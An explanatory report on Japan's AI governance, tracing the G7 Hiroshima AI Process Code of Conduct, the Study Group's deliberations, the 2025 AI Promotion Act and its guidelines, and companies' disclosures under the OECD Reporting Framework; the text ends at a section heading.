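# Japan's AI Institutional Study Group, the AI Promotion Act and the Hiroshima AI Process

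## The Hiroshima AI Process and the rules around it, 2023 to mid-2024

The leaders of the Group of Seven (G7) launched the Hiroshima AI Process in May 2023, during Japan's year as chair, to discuss advanced artificial intelligence, particularly generative AI, which produces content such as text, images and code. The G7 consists of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the European Union also takes part. By December 2023 the process had produced two sets of voluntary principles and a voluntary code of conduct for developers. In July 2024 the Japanese government set up the AI Institutional Study Group (the Study Group) to consider whether Japan needed an AI law, and the AI Promotion Act followed in 2025. The Study Group presented its answer as consistent with the Hiroshima texts. How much that consistency matters depends on what the texts contain,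 how much they leave open, and which foreign rules Japan was considering when it made its choice.

### From the summit to the December framework

In their communiqué of 20 May 2023, the G7 leaders wrote that international governance of new digital technologies "has not necessarily kept pace". The text appears in *Ｇ７広島サミット* (2023), the Japanese Cabinet Office's collection of texts from the Hiroshima summit. The leaders told their ministers to form a working group on generative AI and hold its discussions by the end of the year, together with the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the Global Partnership on AI, an international body that runs practical AI projects. They suggested governance, intellectual property, transparency, foreign disinformation and responsible use as topics.

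During the summit, the newspaper Dawn reported that the EU had that month moved closer to passing what might be the world's first comprehensive AI law, which could set a precedent for other advanced economies. *The Path to Trustworthy AI*, Hiroki Habuka's commentary for the Washington think tank CSIS, divided the G7 members into two groups. Canada and the EU, including France, Germany and Italy, were promoting comprehensive, binding rules, while Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States preferred sector-by-sector guidance. Lawyers call binding rules hard law, and guidelines and codes that carry no legal penalty soft law.

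The communiqué left this gap open. The leaders accepted that approaches "may vary across G7 members" and stressed interoperability, meaning that work a company does to satisfy one country's rules can count towards satisfying another's. For example, a developer that has tested a model for one regulator could give the same results to another. This requires some common ground on what to test and record, but not identical laws.

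The agreed texts came out in stages, which secondary accounts sometimes merge. On 7 September 2023 the digital ministers welcomed an OECD report on the risks and opportunities of generative AI. On 30 October the leaders issued a short statement, the Guiding Principles for organisations developing advanced AI, and the Code of Conduct, all listed in the *G7 Leaders' Statement on the Hiroshima AI Process* (2023) from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The Comprehensive Policy Framework did not yet exist, and in the G7's *Joint Statement by Group of Seven (G–7) Nations Leaders on the Hiroshima* (2023) the leaders instructed ministers to speed up work on it and finish by the end of the year.

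The G7 digital ministers (2023) endorsed the framework on 1 December. It consists of the OECD report, the Guiding Principles, the Code of Conduct, and joint projects on problems such as disinformation. Most of this repackaged earlier work; the new parts were the projects and a second version of the Guiding Principles, for all AI actors. The G7 leaders endorsed the framework on 6 December. The chronology in *Hiroshima AI Process*, a page by the advocacy group Center for AI and Digital Policy, correctly gives the December date, but the background text above it puts the framework in October.

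The ministers also left a work plan for Italy, the next chair. They wanted more governments to support the texts, which Japan pursued from May 2024 through the Friends Group of supporting countries. They also wanted tools to monitor the Code, which led to the OECD's Reporting Framework in 2025.

### The eleven actions

The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* covers "the most advanced AI systems", including foundation models (large models that serve many different tasks). It contains no technical definition or size threshold. CSIS's *Shaping Global AI Governance*, a 2024 study of the process, attributes this to a likely wish to keep up with future systems. The Code's eleven actions have the same headings as the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI System*, but the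 Code adds detail under them.

The Code begins with testing, which takes up the most space. Before release, developers should combine internal tests with independent external ones, including red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail or misbehave. They should test at several checkpoints and keep technical documentation. The Code lists the dangers to look for: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; offensive cyber capabilities; control of physical systems and interference with critical infrastructure; models that copy themselves or train other models; harmful bias; disinformation; and chain reactions that could affect an entire city. The Guiding Principles have no such list. After release (action 2), developers should watch for vulnerabilities, incidents and misuse, and the G7 encourages them to let outsiders report problems, for instance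 through bounties. Under action 5, organisations should publish a risk-management policy, update it regularly and train their staff.

Under action 3, developers should publish a transparency report for each significant new release, covering safety evaluations, the system's limits, its effects on society and the results of red-teaming. Under action 4, they should share evaluation reports and information about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards with each other, governments and researchers. The G7 added that this reporting should protect intellectual property, which gives companies obvious grounds for withholding information.

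Action 6, on security, focuses on model weights, the numerical parameters that determine a model's outputs. Developers should store them in a secure environment, limit access and run a programme to detect insider threats. Under action 7, on content authentication, developers should use watermarks or provenance data "where technically feasible" so that people can recognise AI-generated material. The data should identify the service or model that made the content but need not identify the user.

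Actions 8 and 9 set priorities for research and development. Action 8 covers safety work and risk mitigation, and Action 9 covers the climate crisis, health and education. Action 10 encourages developers to help write international technical standards and, where appropriate, to use them. The last action covers training data, privacy and copyright. The Code is more detailed than the Guiding Principles but weaker on the transparency of training data. The G7 wrote in the Guiding Principles that developers should support "appropriate transparency of training datasets", whereas the Code lists transparency as one of several measures that developers "could" take. The Code does go further in naming copyright-protected content.

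That "could" is typical of the Code's wording. Most of the actions rest on "should", "encouraged" or "where appropriate", and the Code sets no deadlines or compliance thresholds and appoints no one to check compliance. A developer that publishes a long evaluation report and one that publishes two pages could both say in good faith that they follow action 3.

The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for All AI Actors*, from December 2023, extends the eleven principles to organisations and people who deploy, provide or use advanced systems, while noting that some are relevant only to developers. It adds a twelfth principle, that AI actors should share information about new risks and improve their own and, where appropriate, other people's digital literacy, including awareness of how advanced systems can worsen disinformation. The ministers specified in the framework that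 users of open-source systems are not exempt. This wider scope suits Japan because overseas companies supply many of the generative AI systems used there, as the AI Strategic Council / AI Institutional Study Group's *Interim Report* notes. Principles for developers alone would have missed much of Japanese industry.

### Room for different laws

Both October texts address national law in one sentence near the top, which in the Code says that governments "may take their own unique approaches to implementing these actions in different ways". The next paragraph calls on organisations to follow the actions while governments develop "more enduring and/or detailed" approaches.

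This meant the EU could support a voluntary code while finishing a binding statute. The European Commission posted the text on its website the day it came out, as *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Advanced AI Systems* (2023). The United States could point to promises its companies had already made, and Japan could go on issuing guidelines. No member had to pass a law or give one up. In an article on the framework, the Government of Japan acknowledged that the wording keeps "a certain level of abstraction" so that parties with different perspectives can agree on it. Matsuo Yutaka, the University of Tokyo professor who chairs the government's AI Strategic Council, argued in the same article that the Code was still an achievement because it contained specific detail and was completed within seven months.

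The drawback of that agreement is that the texts rule out very little. If governments can implement the Code through either a comprehensive statute with penalties or a set of voluntary guidelines, then a government's statement that its approach is consistent with the Code reveals almost nothing about which one it chose.

The case for the Code has to rest on its practical effects, which the second CSIS study sets out in some detail. A voluntary text can shape what companies regard as good governance. Private contracts can refer to it, and courts may take it into account when they decide who is liable for harm. Governments can also build it into new laws, by citing it or using the same content. This would do the most for interoperability, because companies would then face the same eleven headings in each country. Some developers welcomed the Code on similar grounds. Inflection AI's *We welcome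 the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct for developing advanced AI* praised it for extending White House commitments beyond the United States.

Countries can agree on terms and still impose different duties. Habuka's CSIS commentary had already warned about the term "risk-based", which appears in all the G7 texts. In the EU's law, it means sorting AI systems into fixed categories by purpose and user. In the risk framework of the US standards agency, NIST, it means judging each system by how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. Habuka also argued that unless technical standards match each country's regulations and liability rules, companies will still face inconsistent demands.

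### The EU and US models

The EU's AI Act was the hard-law model. Smuha observes in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council* that the EU chose binding rules, while other regulators had mostly issued ethics guidelines and recommendations. The Act has four tiers of risk. It prohibits a few uses, such as social scoring by governments. High-risk uses, such as AI in critical infrastructure, remain legal, but providers must assess their systems before putting them on the market. The two lower tiers have lighter rules or none.

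General-purpose models, which have no single use, fall under separate rules. Their providers must draw up technical documentation and disclose information about training data. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate those models and report serious incidents. *Article 51* presumes that a model has the high-impact capabilities that put it in this class once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOPs). The European Commission can also include a model below that threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

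A floating-point operation is one step of arithmetic, such as multiplying two decimal numbers. The threshold counts every step in a model's training, so it measures the total amount of calculation, not the speed of the machine. A computing cluster that performs 10^20 operations a second would need about 28 hours to reach 10^25. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) put the cost of such a training run at tens of millions of euros and counted only a handful of companies developing models in this class.

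Little of this applied when Japan began its comparison, so Japan had a finished text to study but no record of enforcement. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. According to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*, the prohibitions applied from February 2025 and the duties for general-purpose models from August 2025, while most of the rest was originally due to apply from August 2026.

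The American approach was looser. In July 2023 leading AI companies made voluntary commitments to the White House on sharing information about risks, research into social harms and investment in cybersecurity. On 30 October 2023, the day the G7 released the Code, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110. Its reporting rules were legally binding under the Defense Production Act, a statute on industrial supply for national defence (Federal Register, 2023). Companies developing the largest "dual-use" models, which have both civilian and military potential, had to tell the government about their training plans, who held the model weights, how the weights were protected, and the results of red-team tests.

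The interim reporting threshold was 10^26 operations, ten times the European figure, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report. The order did not require companies to get a licence before training or releasing a model. By the CSIS study's count, Congress had nearly 80 draft AI bills but had passed no comprehensive AI statute. An executive order is also easy to undo, and President Trump rescinded this one in January 2025.

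The US rules overlap most closely with the Code on testing. Until NIST had written its guidance, American companies were to report any red-team results on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influence over real or virtual events, and self-replication. The Code lists three of these subjects, and the other, influence over events, is close to its concern with disinformation. A developer could have used much of the same testing for both, but reporting results to the US government was mandatory, while publishing them under the Code was voluntary.

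### Japan's own starting point

On 19 April 2024, Japan's economy ministry (METI) and communications ministry issued the AI Guidelines for Business, which merged three older documents from 2017, 2019 and 2022. According to METI's *AI Guidelines for Business Ver 1.0 Compiled* (2024), the work began in May 2023, when the AI Strategic Council called for a review in light of generative AI. A month of public comment followed in early 2024.

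The guidelines address three kinds of business: those that develop AI, those that build it into products and services, and those that use it in their work. They do not cover private users or suppliers of data. Ten principles, including safety, fairness, privacy and transparency, apply to all three groups, and an appendix gives practical advice on carrying them out. The *Outline of "AI Guidelines for Business Ver1.0"* (2024), from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications and Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, describes the aim as supporting voluntary efforts. The ministries treat the guidelines as a living document and had reached version 1.2 by March 2026.

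The guidelines have a separate part for businesses involved in advanced AI, which repeats the twelve Hiroshima principles for all AI actors almost word for word. The appendix for developers adds material from the Code of Conduct. Japan had therefore written the G7 texts into its domestic soft law three months before the Study Group existed. The outline states that advanced AI businesses "should comply" with these principles, but the guidelines set no penalty for companies that ignore them.

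Japan had no statute specific to AI, but other laws still applied to it. In June 2023 the Personal Information Protection Commission warned businesses and public bodies to follow the privacy statute when they use generative AI, and in March 2024 a government copyright panel set out how existing copyright law applies to training and output. The AI Institutional Study Group later wrote that the country had relied mainly on soft law and had not considered AI-specific legislation. This was truer of the government than of the ruling Liberal Democratic Party, which in February 2024 had put forward a concept note for a basic law on responsible AI, aimed at advanced foundation models with a significant impact on society.

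## How the Study Group and the AI Promotion Act used the Hiroshima texts, 2024 to 2026

The Study Group first met on 2 August 2024, in a joint session with its parent body, the AI Strategic Council. Prime Minister Kishida Fumio told the members that foreign leaders and the heads of AI companies often brought up the Hiroshima AI Process with him, and that the world was watching to see what system Japan would build at home. He left open whether that system needed a law. According to the official minutes, AI戦略会議・AI制度研究会's *AI戦略会議（第11回）・AI制度研究会（第1回）合同会議 議事要旨* (2024), he set four principles: Japan should manage risk while promoting innovation, keep its rules flexible enough for a fast-changing technology, aim for international interoperability and conformity with international guidelines, and make sure the government bought and used AI properly.

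The third principle combines two aims, conformity with international guidelines and interoperability. A company conforms to the guidelines by following texts such as the Code of Conduct. Interoperability depends on what other countries' laws require, so a company that follows every action in the Code may still have much separate work to do to meet EU requirements. The Study Group discussed this gap several times but never fully resolved it.

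### Views inside the panel

The minutes do not name the members who spoke. At the first meeting, one member proposed that companies developing AI models should report to the government regularly on how they manage risk, and also after serious incidents. Existing laws and guidelines would cover everyone else. Another member pointed out that countries were passing different laws and thought Japan should accept the differences and look for ways to connect the systems. A third asked whether Japan would adopt the values Europeans list (human rights, democracy and the rule of law) or put forward its own.

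After the main session, one member described presenting the AI Guidelines for Business to overseas companies. When the companies heard that there was no penalty, they turned their attention to something else. The member still wanted Japan to hold back on hard law for now, and said that the major companies did follow soft law, but thought Japan might need legal force to obtain information.

The companies that testified on 10 September mostly preferred soft law and existing statutes. A lawyer from the AI company ABEJA argued that publishing red-teaming results meant little while developers had no common method or dataset. This is a fair objection to action 3 of the Code. Preferred Networks, a Japanese developer, doubted that foreign companies would hand over security-related information even if Japanese law required it. The Study Group's minutes (AI制度研究会, 2024) record that a member said in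 the discussion afterwards that the United States had reporting duties and Europe had regulation, and that Japan needed to decide what it would do.

On the morning of 26 December, the secretariat presented a draft of the Interim Report and proposed a statutory basis for guidelines that conform to the Hiroshima AI Process and similar norms. But members said that companies cared most about compatibility with foreign rules and for now had to comply with the EU's AI Act because it was the strictest (AI制度研究会, 2024, minutes). If that is right, a Japanese exporter gains little from domestic guidelines that match the G7 texts, since its work for the EU already goes further.

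The members met again half an hour later with Kishida's successor, Ishiba Shigeru, and gave him different views of Japan's position. One welcomed the draft as the basis of a Japanese model that would leave most risks to existing laws and fill the gaps with a new AI law, unlike the EU's comprehensive regulation. This member expected the model to attract AI companies to Japan. Another thought the contrast between a hard-law EU and a soft-law United States was out of date, because both systems were changing quickly, and wanted Japan to help shape the change.

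The most awkward comment was about the OECD's AI Principles, a voluntary text that Japan had helped push through. Under Principle 1.3, people harmed by an AI decision should be able to get an explanation and challenge the result. The member did not believe that Japanese employers who use AI in recruitment complied with this, and added that surveys showed little awareness of the principles. All three views are in AI戦略会議・AI制度研究会's *AI戦略会議（第12回）・AI制度研究会（第6回）合同会議 議事要旨* (2024). The remark about recruitment is one person's judgement, without figures, but it is directly relevant to a plan that relied on companies following another voluntary international text.

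Ishiba told his ministers to prepare a bill soon. The government would write guidelines in line with the Hiroshima AI Process, encourage companies to comply, investigate malicious cases and collect information from developers. He wanted the result to be a model for the world, which Japan would promote through the Friends Group and other channels.

### The reasoning in the Interim Report

In the final Japanese text, published by the Cabinet Office, the Study Group argues for interoperability on the grounds that people in Japan use foreign AI services over the internet and people abroad can use Japanese ones. It reasons that if the safety norms that apply in Japan are interoperable with international norms, Japanese companies can enter foreign markets more smoothly and people in Japan can access AI services from all over the world. The benefit to exporters is clear, but users benefit only if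 foreign providers would otherwise avoid a country with unusual rules, and the Study Group gave no example of a provider doing so.

Foreign providers had to come under the system for a similar reason. People in Japan use their services every day, and rules that bound only domestic companies would put those companies at a disadvantage. The Study Group recommended considering rules that expressly cover foreign businesses, and suggested that officials could deal with them through their Japanese branch or representative if they had one. It acknowledged that some foreign businesses would be hard to reach.

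The Study Group's argument for government guidelines starts with how AI products pass from one company to another. A developer trains a model and hands it to a provider, which may train it further before offering it to users. The model's abilities and risks may have changed by then, and users have no way of knowing what the developer did about them. The Study Group therefore wanted developers, providers and users to share necessary information, within limits that protect trade secrets. It used the Guiding Principles for all AI actors to address responsible conduct more generally. It said the state should write guidelines that take account of the intent of such international norms, and encourage companies to follow them voluntarily.

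The government could not do fact-finding without information held by companies, some of them abroad, so the Study Group wanted a statute that gave it a legal basis for requesting that information. Officials would have to learn how companies develop and use AI. When a system seriously harmed people's rights, or was likely to, they would also have to establish the cause, advise those involved and inform the public. The Study Group also used the Hiroshima AI Process to restrain the officials making these requests, who were to respect principles the G7 had confirmed there, including the rule of law, due process and privacy.

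The Study Group argued that Japanese companies take compliance so seriously that new regulation might make them hold back from research and new services. It therefore wanted to limit legal regulation to problems that voluntary effort could not be expected to solve. It also argued that a law without penalties can influence companies just by stating their duties. The electronics industry association JEITA objected that the argument should not rest on the character of Japanese companies, because foreign companies supply much of the generative AI used in Japan.

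The Study Group also declined to adopt a computing threshold like the EU's or the one in the former US order, arguing that some high-performing models do not depend on scale. This decision is in tension with interoperability. JEITA wanted Japan to align such criteria, including training compute, with those of other countries, and Meta warned that any criteria unique to Japan would need a clear justification.

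### The consultation and the final text

These objections came from a public consultation that ran from 27 December 2024 to 23 January 2025. Of the 4,557 comments, 4,217 came from 1,868 individuals and 340 from 38 companies and other organisations. According to the results released by Japan's Cabinet Office, many individuals asked for regulation with penalties, compulsory disclosure of training data and measures against deepfakes, while organisations worried about the burden of investigations and certification and asked for consistency with rules abroad.

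Microsoft, JEITA and the AI Governance Association, a Japanese industry body, proposed using the Hiroshima texts through the OECD's Reporting Framework, so that a company could reuse one report to meet Japan's expectations. This would have been a practical way to achieve interoperability. The secretariat replied, as it did to most comments, that the opinion would inform later policy.

The AI Governance Association also noticed some duplication. The AI Guidelines for Business already contained provisions drawn from the Hiroshima texts, so it was unclear what a second set of guidelines would add. Amazon and the Business Software Alliance asked the government to avoid overlap, and Google wanted the new guidelines to contain little detail.

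The Study Group and the Council adopted the Interim Report on 4 February 2025. The secretariat told them that the revisions did not change its substance, according to AI戦略会議・AI制度研究会's *AI戦略会議（第13回）・AI制度研究会（第7回）合同会議 議事要旨* (2025). Most revisions updated the text, for example to cover the new US policy, or added to the table of risks and relevant laws. The revision that mattered most for the Hiroshima texts was a list of examples of what the future guidelines could include. Developers might take steps to reduce inappropriate outputs and disclose information about a system's risks, and the government should consider including support for appropriate transparency of training datasets.

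The last example closely follows the Guiding Principles, which are firmer on this point than the Code. In its reply to people who had asked for regulation and penalties, the secretariat cited the new list, which gives possible contents for voluntary guidelines.

### From the report to the Act

The Diet passed the AI Promotion Act on 28 May 2025, and it came fully into force on 1 September. The Act's purpose, under Article 1, is to promote AI research and use to improve people's lives and develop the economy. In the Cabinet Office's text, the definition in Article 2 covers technology that performs the intellectual functions of human cognition, inference and judgement. The definition has no separate category for the advanced systems that the Code addresses.

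International cooperation became one of the Act's basic principles. In a December 2024 outline of the bill, Japan's Cabinet Office proposed that Japan promote AI in cooperation with other countries and take a leading role in that cooperation. Article 3 of the Act keeps both proposals. Article 17 adds that the state is to promote international cooperation and take an active part in drawing up international norms. These provisions direct the government and impose no obligations on developers.

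Article 13 requires the state to prepare guidelines in line with the intent of international norms, as Japan's Cabinet Office explained when it later consulted on the guidelines. The article does not name the Hiroshima AI Process. The wording had loosened over ten months. Kishida spoke of conformity with international guidelines, the Study Group wrote of taking account of the intent of norms such as the Hiroshima texts, and the Diet settled on the intent of international norms in general.

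The general wording is practical because the G7 describes the Code as a living document, and a statute that named it might need amending whenever the G7 revised or replaced it. The wording also lets the government draw on the OECD's principles or later agreements. But Article 13 does not bind Japan to any of the Code's eleven actions. A future government could drop most of them from its guidelines and still argue that it had kept to the intent of international norms.

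The Study Group's proposals on fact-finding became Article 16, under which the state collects information on AI development and use, analyses cases in which improper use has infringed people's rights, and gives companies guidance, advice and information in response. Article 7 in turn requires businesses that develop, provide or use AI-based products and services to cooperate with government measures, and it does not distinguish between Japanese and foreign companies. According to *日本の AI 法制*, a newsletter by the law firm One Asia Lawyers (2026), the Act has 28 articles and no penalties, and in effect only Article 7 addresses companies.

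### The guidelines and the Basic Plan

The Cabinet Office took comments on the draft guidelines for one week, from 5 to 11 December 2025, compared with four weeks for the Interim Report. An expert panel under Matsuo Yutaka, who had chaired the Study Group, was discussing the draft at the time. The Cabinet Office listed eleven members as attending the panel's meeting on 5 December, eight of whom had served on the Study Group or the AI Strategic Council.

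The AI Strategic Headquarters, which consists of the prime minister and the whole cabinet, adopted the text on 19 December. The provisional English translation is titled *Guideline for Ensuring the Appropriateness of Research & Development and Utilization* (2025). The guideline covers everyone to whom the Act assigns a role, from research institutions and businesses to local governments and the public, so its audience is far wider than the Code's. In March 2026, for example, the health ministry asked the Japan Hospital Association to tell its members about the guideline, although few hospitals will ever train a foundation model.

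The Cabinet Office's one-page summary of the draft lists ten elements: human-centred AI, fairness, safety, transparency, accountability, security, privacy, fair competition, AI literacy and innovation. These match the ten principles in the AI Guidelines for Business, with small differences in wording. The organisations that had warned about duplication were right about the framework, although the new guidelines have a statutory basis that the older ones lack.

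The summary also gives businesses and research institutions four main tasks, each of which corresponds to part of the Code:

| Task in the 2025 guidelines | Nearest Hiroshima action | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Set up and run AI governance | Action 5, risk-management policies | The Code also asks organisations to publish and update these policies |
| Be transparent, to build trust with those affected | Action 3, public reporting | The Code asks for a report on each significant release |
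| Use technology to ensure sufficient safety | Action 1, testing before release | The Code specifies independent testing and lists dangers to look for |
| Show consideration for data holders and others | Action 11, training data, privacy and copyright | The Code names specific safeguards for personal data and copyright |

The guidelines' summary turns the Code's specific requests into general aims. It has no separate item for watermarking, safety research, protecting model weights, or sharing information about dangerous capabilities, all of which the Code covers separately. It makes AI literacy one of its ten elements, whereas the Code mentions digital literacy only as part of action 9. It also includes fair competition, which is not among the Code's eleven actions.

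The detailed G7 text remains in the AI Guidelines for Business. Their annex for developers still included the Code of Conduct in March 2026, according to *AI事業者ガイドライン（第1.2版）概要*, an overview by 総務省・経済産業省 (2026), the communications and economy ministries. Developers therefore have to look beyond the guidelines that the Act requires to find out how the Hiroshima AI Process applies to them.

On 23 December 2025 the cabinet adopted the first AI Basic Plan, which Article 18 requires. *AI関連制度整備の世界的潮流* (津田 and 藤井, 2026), a newsletter from the law firm Nishimura & Asahi, lists the plan's three principles: combining innovation with risk management, responding flexibly, and running domestic and foreign policy as one. The first two repeat what Kishida asked for in August 2024. The third is broader than his call for conformity with international guidelines.

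Most of the plan concerns promotion. Anderson Mori & Tomotsune (2026), another law firm, summarise its programme as wider use of AI, a stronger domestic industry, governance, and economic and social reform. The governance part comes closest to the Code. It provides for regular review throughout a system's life. It also provides for strengthening the AI Safety Institute, the government body that develops AI evaluation methods, so that it can carry out technical evaluations. Public evaluators could supply some of the independent testing the Code calls for, but they would need developers to cooperate.

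### If a developer ignores the guidelines

If a company releases a powerful model in Japan and publishes nothing about its safety tests, the government can ask for information and point to the duty to cooperate in Article 7. It can then study the case, offer guidance or advice under Article 16, and tell the public what it has learned. The Act gives it no power to fine the company, order it to run the tests or take the model off the market.

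The pressure this creates depends on the company. A large developer with Japanese customers has a reputation to protect, and the government can also make safety a condition when it buys AI. A foreign company with no office in Japan has less to lose. At the Study Group's first meeting, a member said that foreign listeners had lost interest once they learned there was no penalty.

Other laws apply if the model causes harm they already cover, such as fraud, defamation, or breaches of privacy and copyright. In the Interim Report, the Study Group listed the statutes relevant to each main risk. For the risk that people lose control of an artificial general intelligence (a system with human-level ability across many tasks), it wrote "none". The Code calls for developers to test for a related danger, models that copy themselves or train other models. If a developer skips that test, the Japanese government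 can give advice under Article 16, but by the Study Group's account Japan has no other law designed for the problem.

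## The OECD reporting framework and what companies disclosed, 2024 to 2026

The AI Promotion Act has no penalties, so Japanese officials depend largely on what developers choose to tell them. Much of what developers have said publicly about the Code of Conduct is in their answers to the Reporting Framework, a questionnaire that the OECD has run since February 2025. The OECD does not check whether the answers are true. The G7 wanted reports that outsiders could compare, and by the end of November 2026, 44 organisations had published at least one report, including most of the leading American developers.

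### What organisations have to answer

To take part, an organisation must be based in an OECD country, a member country of the Global Partnership on AI, or a country that adheres to the OECD's recommendation on AI. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a study of the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) framework for the Brookings Institution, points out that these rules exclude organisations from as many as 13 Friends Group countries, such as Indonesia and Nigeria. Within the eligible countries, almost anyone who works with AI can report, because the OECD defines an advanced system as one that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs. Organisations that have reported include OpenAI, Microsoft and a Korean preparatory school.

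The original version had 39 questions in seven sections: identifying risks, managing risks and information security, public reporting on AI systems, internal governance and incidents, labelling AI-generated content, safety research, and benefits to society. The OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct* matches each section to actions in the Code. A few questions need only a yes or no, but most call for a written answer. The longest, on security, has five parts, including how the organisation limits access to unreleased model weights and whether it has a programme to detect insider threats. The OECD estimates in its instructions, *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, that the form takes three to four hours, which is realistic only for a company that has already documented the answers.

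Organisations must confirm that their answers are accurate to the best of their knowledge, and the OECD then publishes them in full. Its staff check that the organisation is in an eligible country, that it has answered every question and that its links work. They do not assess the substance of the answers, so a false one would probably come to light only if an employee, journalist or competitor exposed it. The OECD can ask for supporting information in private, and it can remove an organisation from its list of participants for giving inaccurate information or acting contrary to its report. The OECD states that listing an organisation does not endorse its practices or certify that it complies with the Code.

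The rules require a new report at least every 12 months, but in its public announcements the OECD has only invited organisations to update their reports annually.

### The pilot and the first round

The OECD tested a draft questionnaire from 9 July to 6 September 2024, while Italy chaired the G7. According to the Italian presidency's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024), 20 organisations from 10 countries took part, including developers of advanced systems and firms that audit AI. The Study Group held its first meeting during the pilot. After the pilot, the OECD set out to build a simpler online form and to compare the draft with other reporting schemes so that companies would not have to duplicate work. According to *Hiroshima AI Process and Reporting Framework* (2025), by the Japanese officials Teramura and Iida, the G7 agreed the final questionnaire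 in December 2024.

The OECD launched the Reporting Framework on 7 February 2025 (OECD, 2025), three days after the Study Group adopted its Interim Report. Thirteen companies had already pledged to report. Seven were Japanese: Fujitsu, KDDI, NEC, NTT, Preferred Networks, Rakuten and SoftBank. The others were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Salesforce. All except Amazon had reported by late April, and Amazon reported in October.

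Published totals for the first round range from 19 to 25 because reports kept arriving after the April deadline. The dates in the OECD's list explain each total. The figure of 25 comes from a guide by Japan's communications ministry (2026) for prospective participants.

| Date of latest report | Total | New since the previous total | Where the total appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 April 2025 | 19 | First group of reports | OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency* |
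| 28 May 2025 | 20 | TELUS Digital | OECD's analysis of September 2025 |
| 18 November 2025 | 24 | Milestone, Amazon, Hitachi, ABEJA | Bogen and colleagues |
| 29 December 2025 | 25 | Infosys | Japan's communications ministry |

The introduction to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* gives the impression that the 2025 analysis covered all 25 reports. It covered 20.

Nine of the 25 reports came from Japan, more than from any other country, and seven came from the United States. ABEJA submitted one of the Japanese reports, despite its lawyer's doubts about publishing red-teaming results. Meta, xAI and Mistral AI had not submitted a report by the end of November 2026, and no organisation based in China appears on the list. Meta and Mistral were among the 17 organisations that helped design the questionnaire. Fewer than half of the 17 had submitted a report when Bogen and colleagues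 counted.

### What the first reports contained

The OECD's *How are AI developers managing risks?*, published in September 2025, found that the widest gap was between large technology firms and other organisations. The large firms had more advanced ways of assessing risks to society, and developers of highly capable models had set capability thresholds that trigger extra safeguards. Most organisations told users when they were dealing with AI, but few outside the large firms used watermarks or other technical means of tracing content, which the Code requests in action 7. Companies that sell to consumers tended to publish documents about their models, while those that sell to other businesses disclosed information mainly to customers through contracts, where the public cannot see it.

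According to the OECD's summary of the findings, *G7 AI transparency reporting*, several participants said that filling in the form had an unexpected benefit. It made their technical, legal and executive teams talk to each other and settle who was responsible for what. This is plausible, and the benefit does not depend on anyone outside the company reading the report, but the evidence is the participants' own accounts.

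The OECD first asked organisations how they define and classify AI risks, and two companies answered differently in their April 2025 reports. Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) gives one sentence referring readers to a section of the company's Transparency Hub, a website about its safety practices, and handles most of the other questions the same way. NTT (2025), the Japanese telecommunications group, answered in the report itself. It uses a common checklist and sorts AI uses into three levels of risk: unacceptable (which it prohibits), high and limited.

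Because Anthropic links to its website, it has only one set of documents to maintain, and those may well contain more detail than any questionnaire answer. But the website can change, so someone who follows the link a year later may not find what the company was referring to. NTT's answer is fixed, though it gives no example of a use at any of the three levels. NTT also disclosed that it did not publish information about its training data, had not yet issued a transparency report and ran no incentive scheme for people who find vulnerabilities.

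NTT's levels resemble the tiers in the EU's AI Act, and the company wrote that it aligns its risk definitions with that Act, the Hiroshima Code and Japan's AI Guidelines for Business. Hersey (2025), in *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?*, noted that the reporting organisations often cited EU legislation as an influence on their governance. Members of the Study Group had made a similar observation about companies in December 2024. Some of what companies report under the Code may therefore be work they would have done for the EU anyway.

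### Why the reports are hard to compare

Bogen and colleagues read the 24 reports available in November 2025, surveyed 110 people and interviewed some of those involved. They concluded that most answers were high-level and difficult to verify. Companies described red-teaming programmes but rarely gave error rates or test scores, and most did not clearly distinguish current practices from planned ones. The lack of detail was partly due to the wording of the questions, since a company asked whether it has a privacy policy can answer yes without elaborating.

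The reports also differed in scope. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten mixed these with material on particular models, and one concentrated on its models. Eight wrote mainly as developers and six as deployers (organisations that put AI systems to use). The scope sometimes shifted within a single report. NTT described how it filters data for the language models it provides, but answered the OECD's question about protecting model weights by saying that its systems used existing foundation models that it did not train further.

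The reports ran from 9 to 60 pages, but longer reports did not necessarily disclose more. TELUS Digital's report is 43 pages long in Brookings' *HAIP Report Annex* (2026), although the company marked several sections as not applicable because it does not deploy advanced AI systems. NTT's report is 12 pages long. The companies under the most public scrutiny had the staff to answer fully, but they sometimes gave less detail than smaller companies and relied on links to their own documents.

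In its original questionnaire, the OECD did not ask organisations to go through the Code's list of dangers, so a developer could answer all 39 questions without mentioning biological weapons or models that copy themselves.

Bogen and colleagues recommended more structured questions, some quantitative measures, separate guidance for developers and deployers, and a statement of which parts of a report an independent auditor had reviewed. Participants had asked the OECD for some of the same changes, but they strongly opposed any ranking of reports, which they thought would penalise honesty and discourage others from taking part. They have a point, since a company that admits a weakness would score worse than one that leaves it out. But business customers choosing between AI suppliers have to rank them somehow, and the reports were meant partly to help with that choice.

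### Version 2.0

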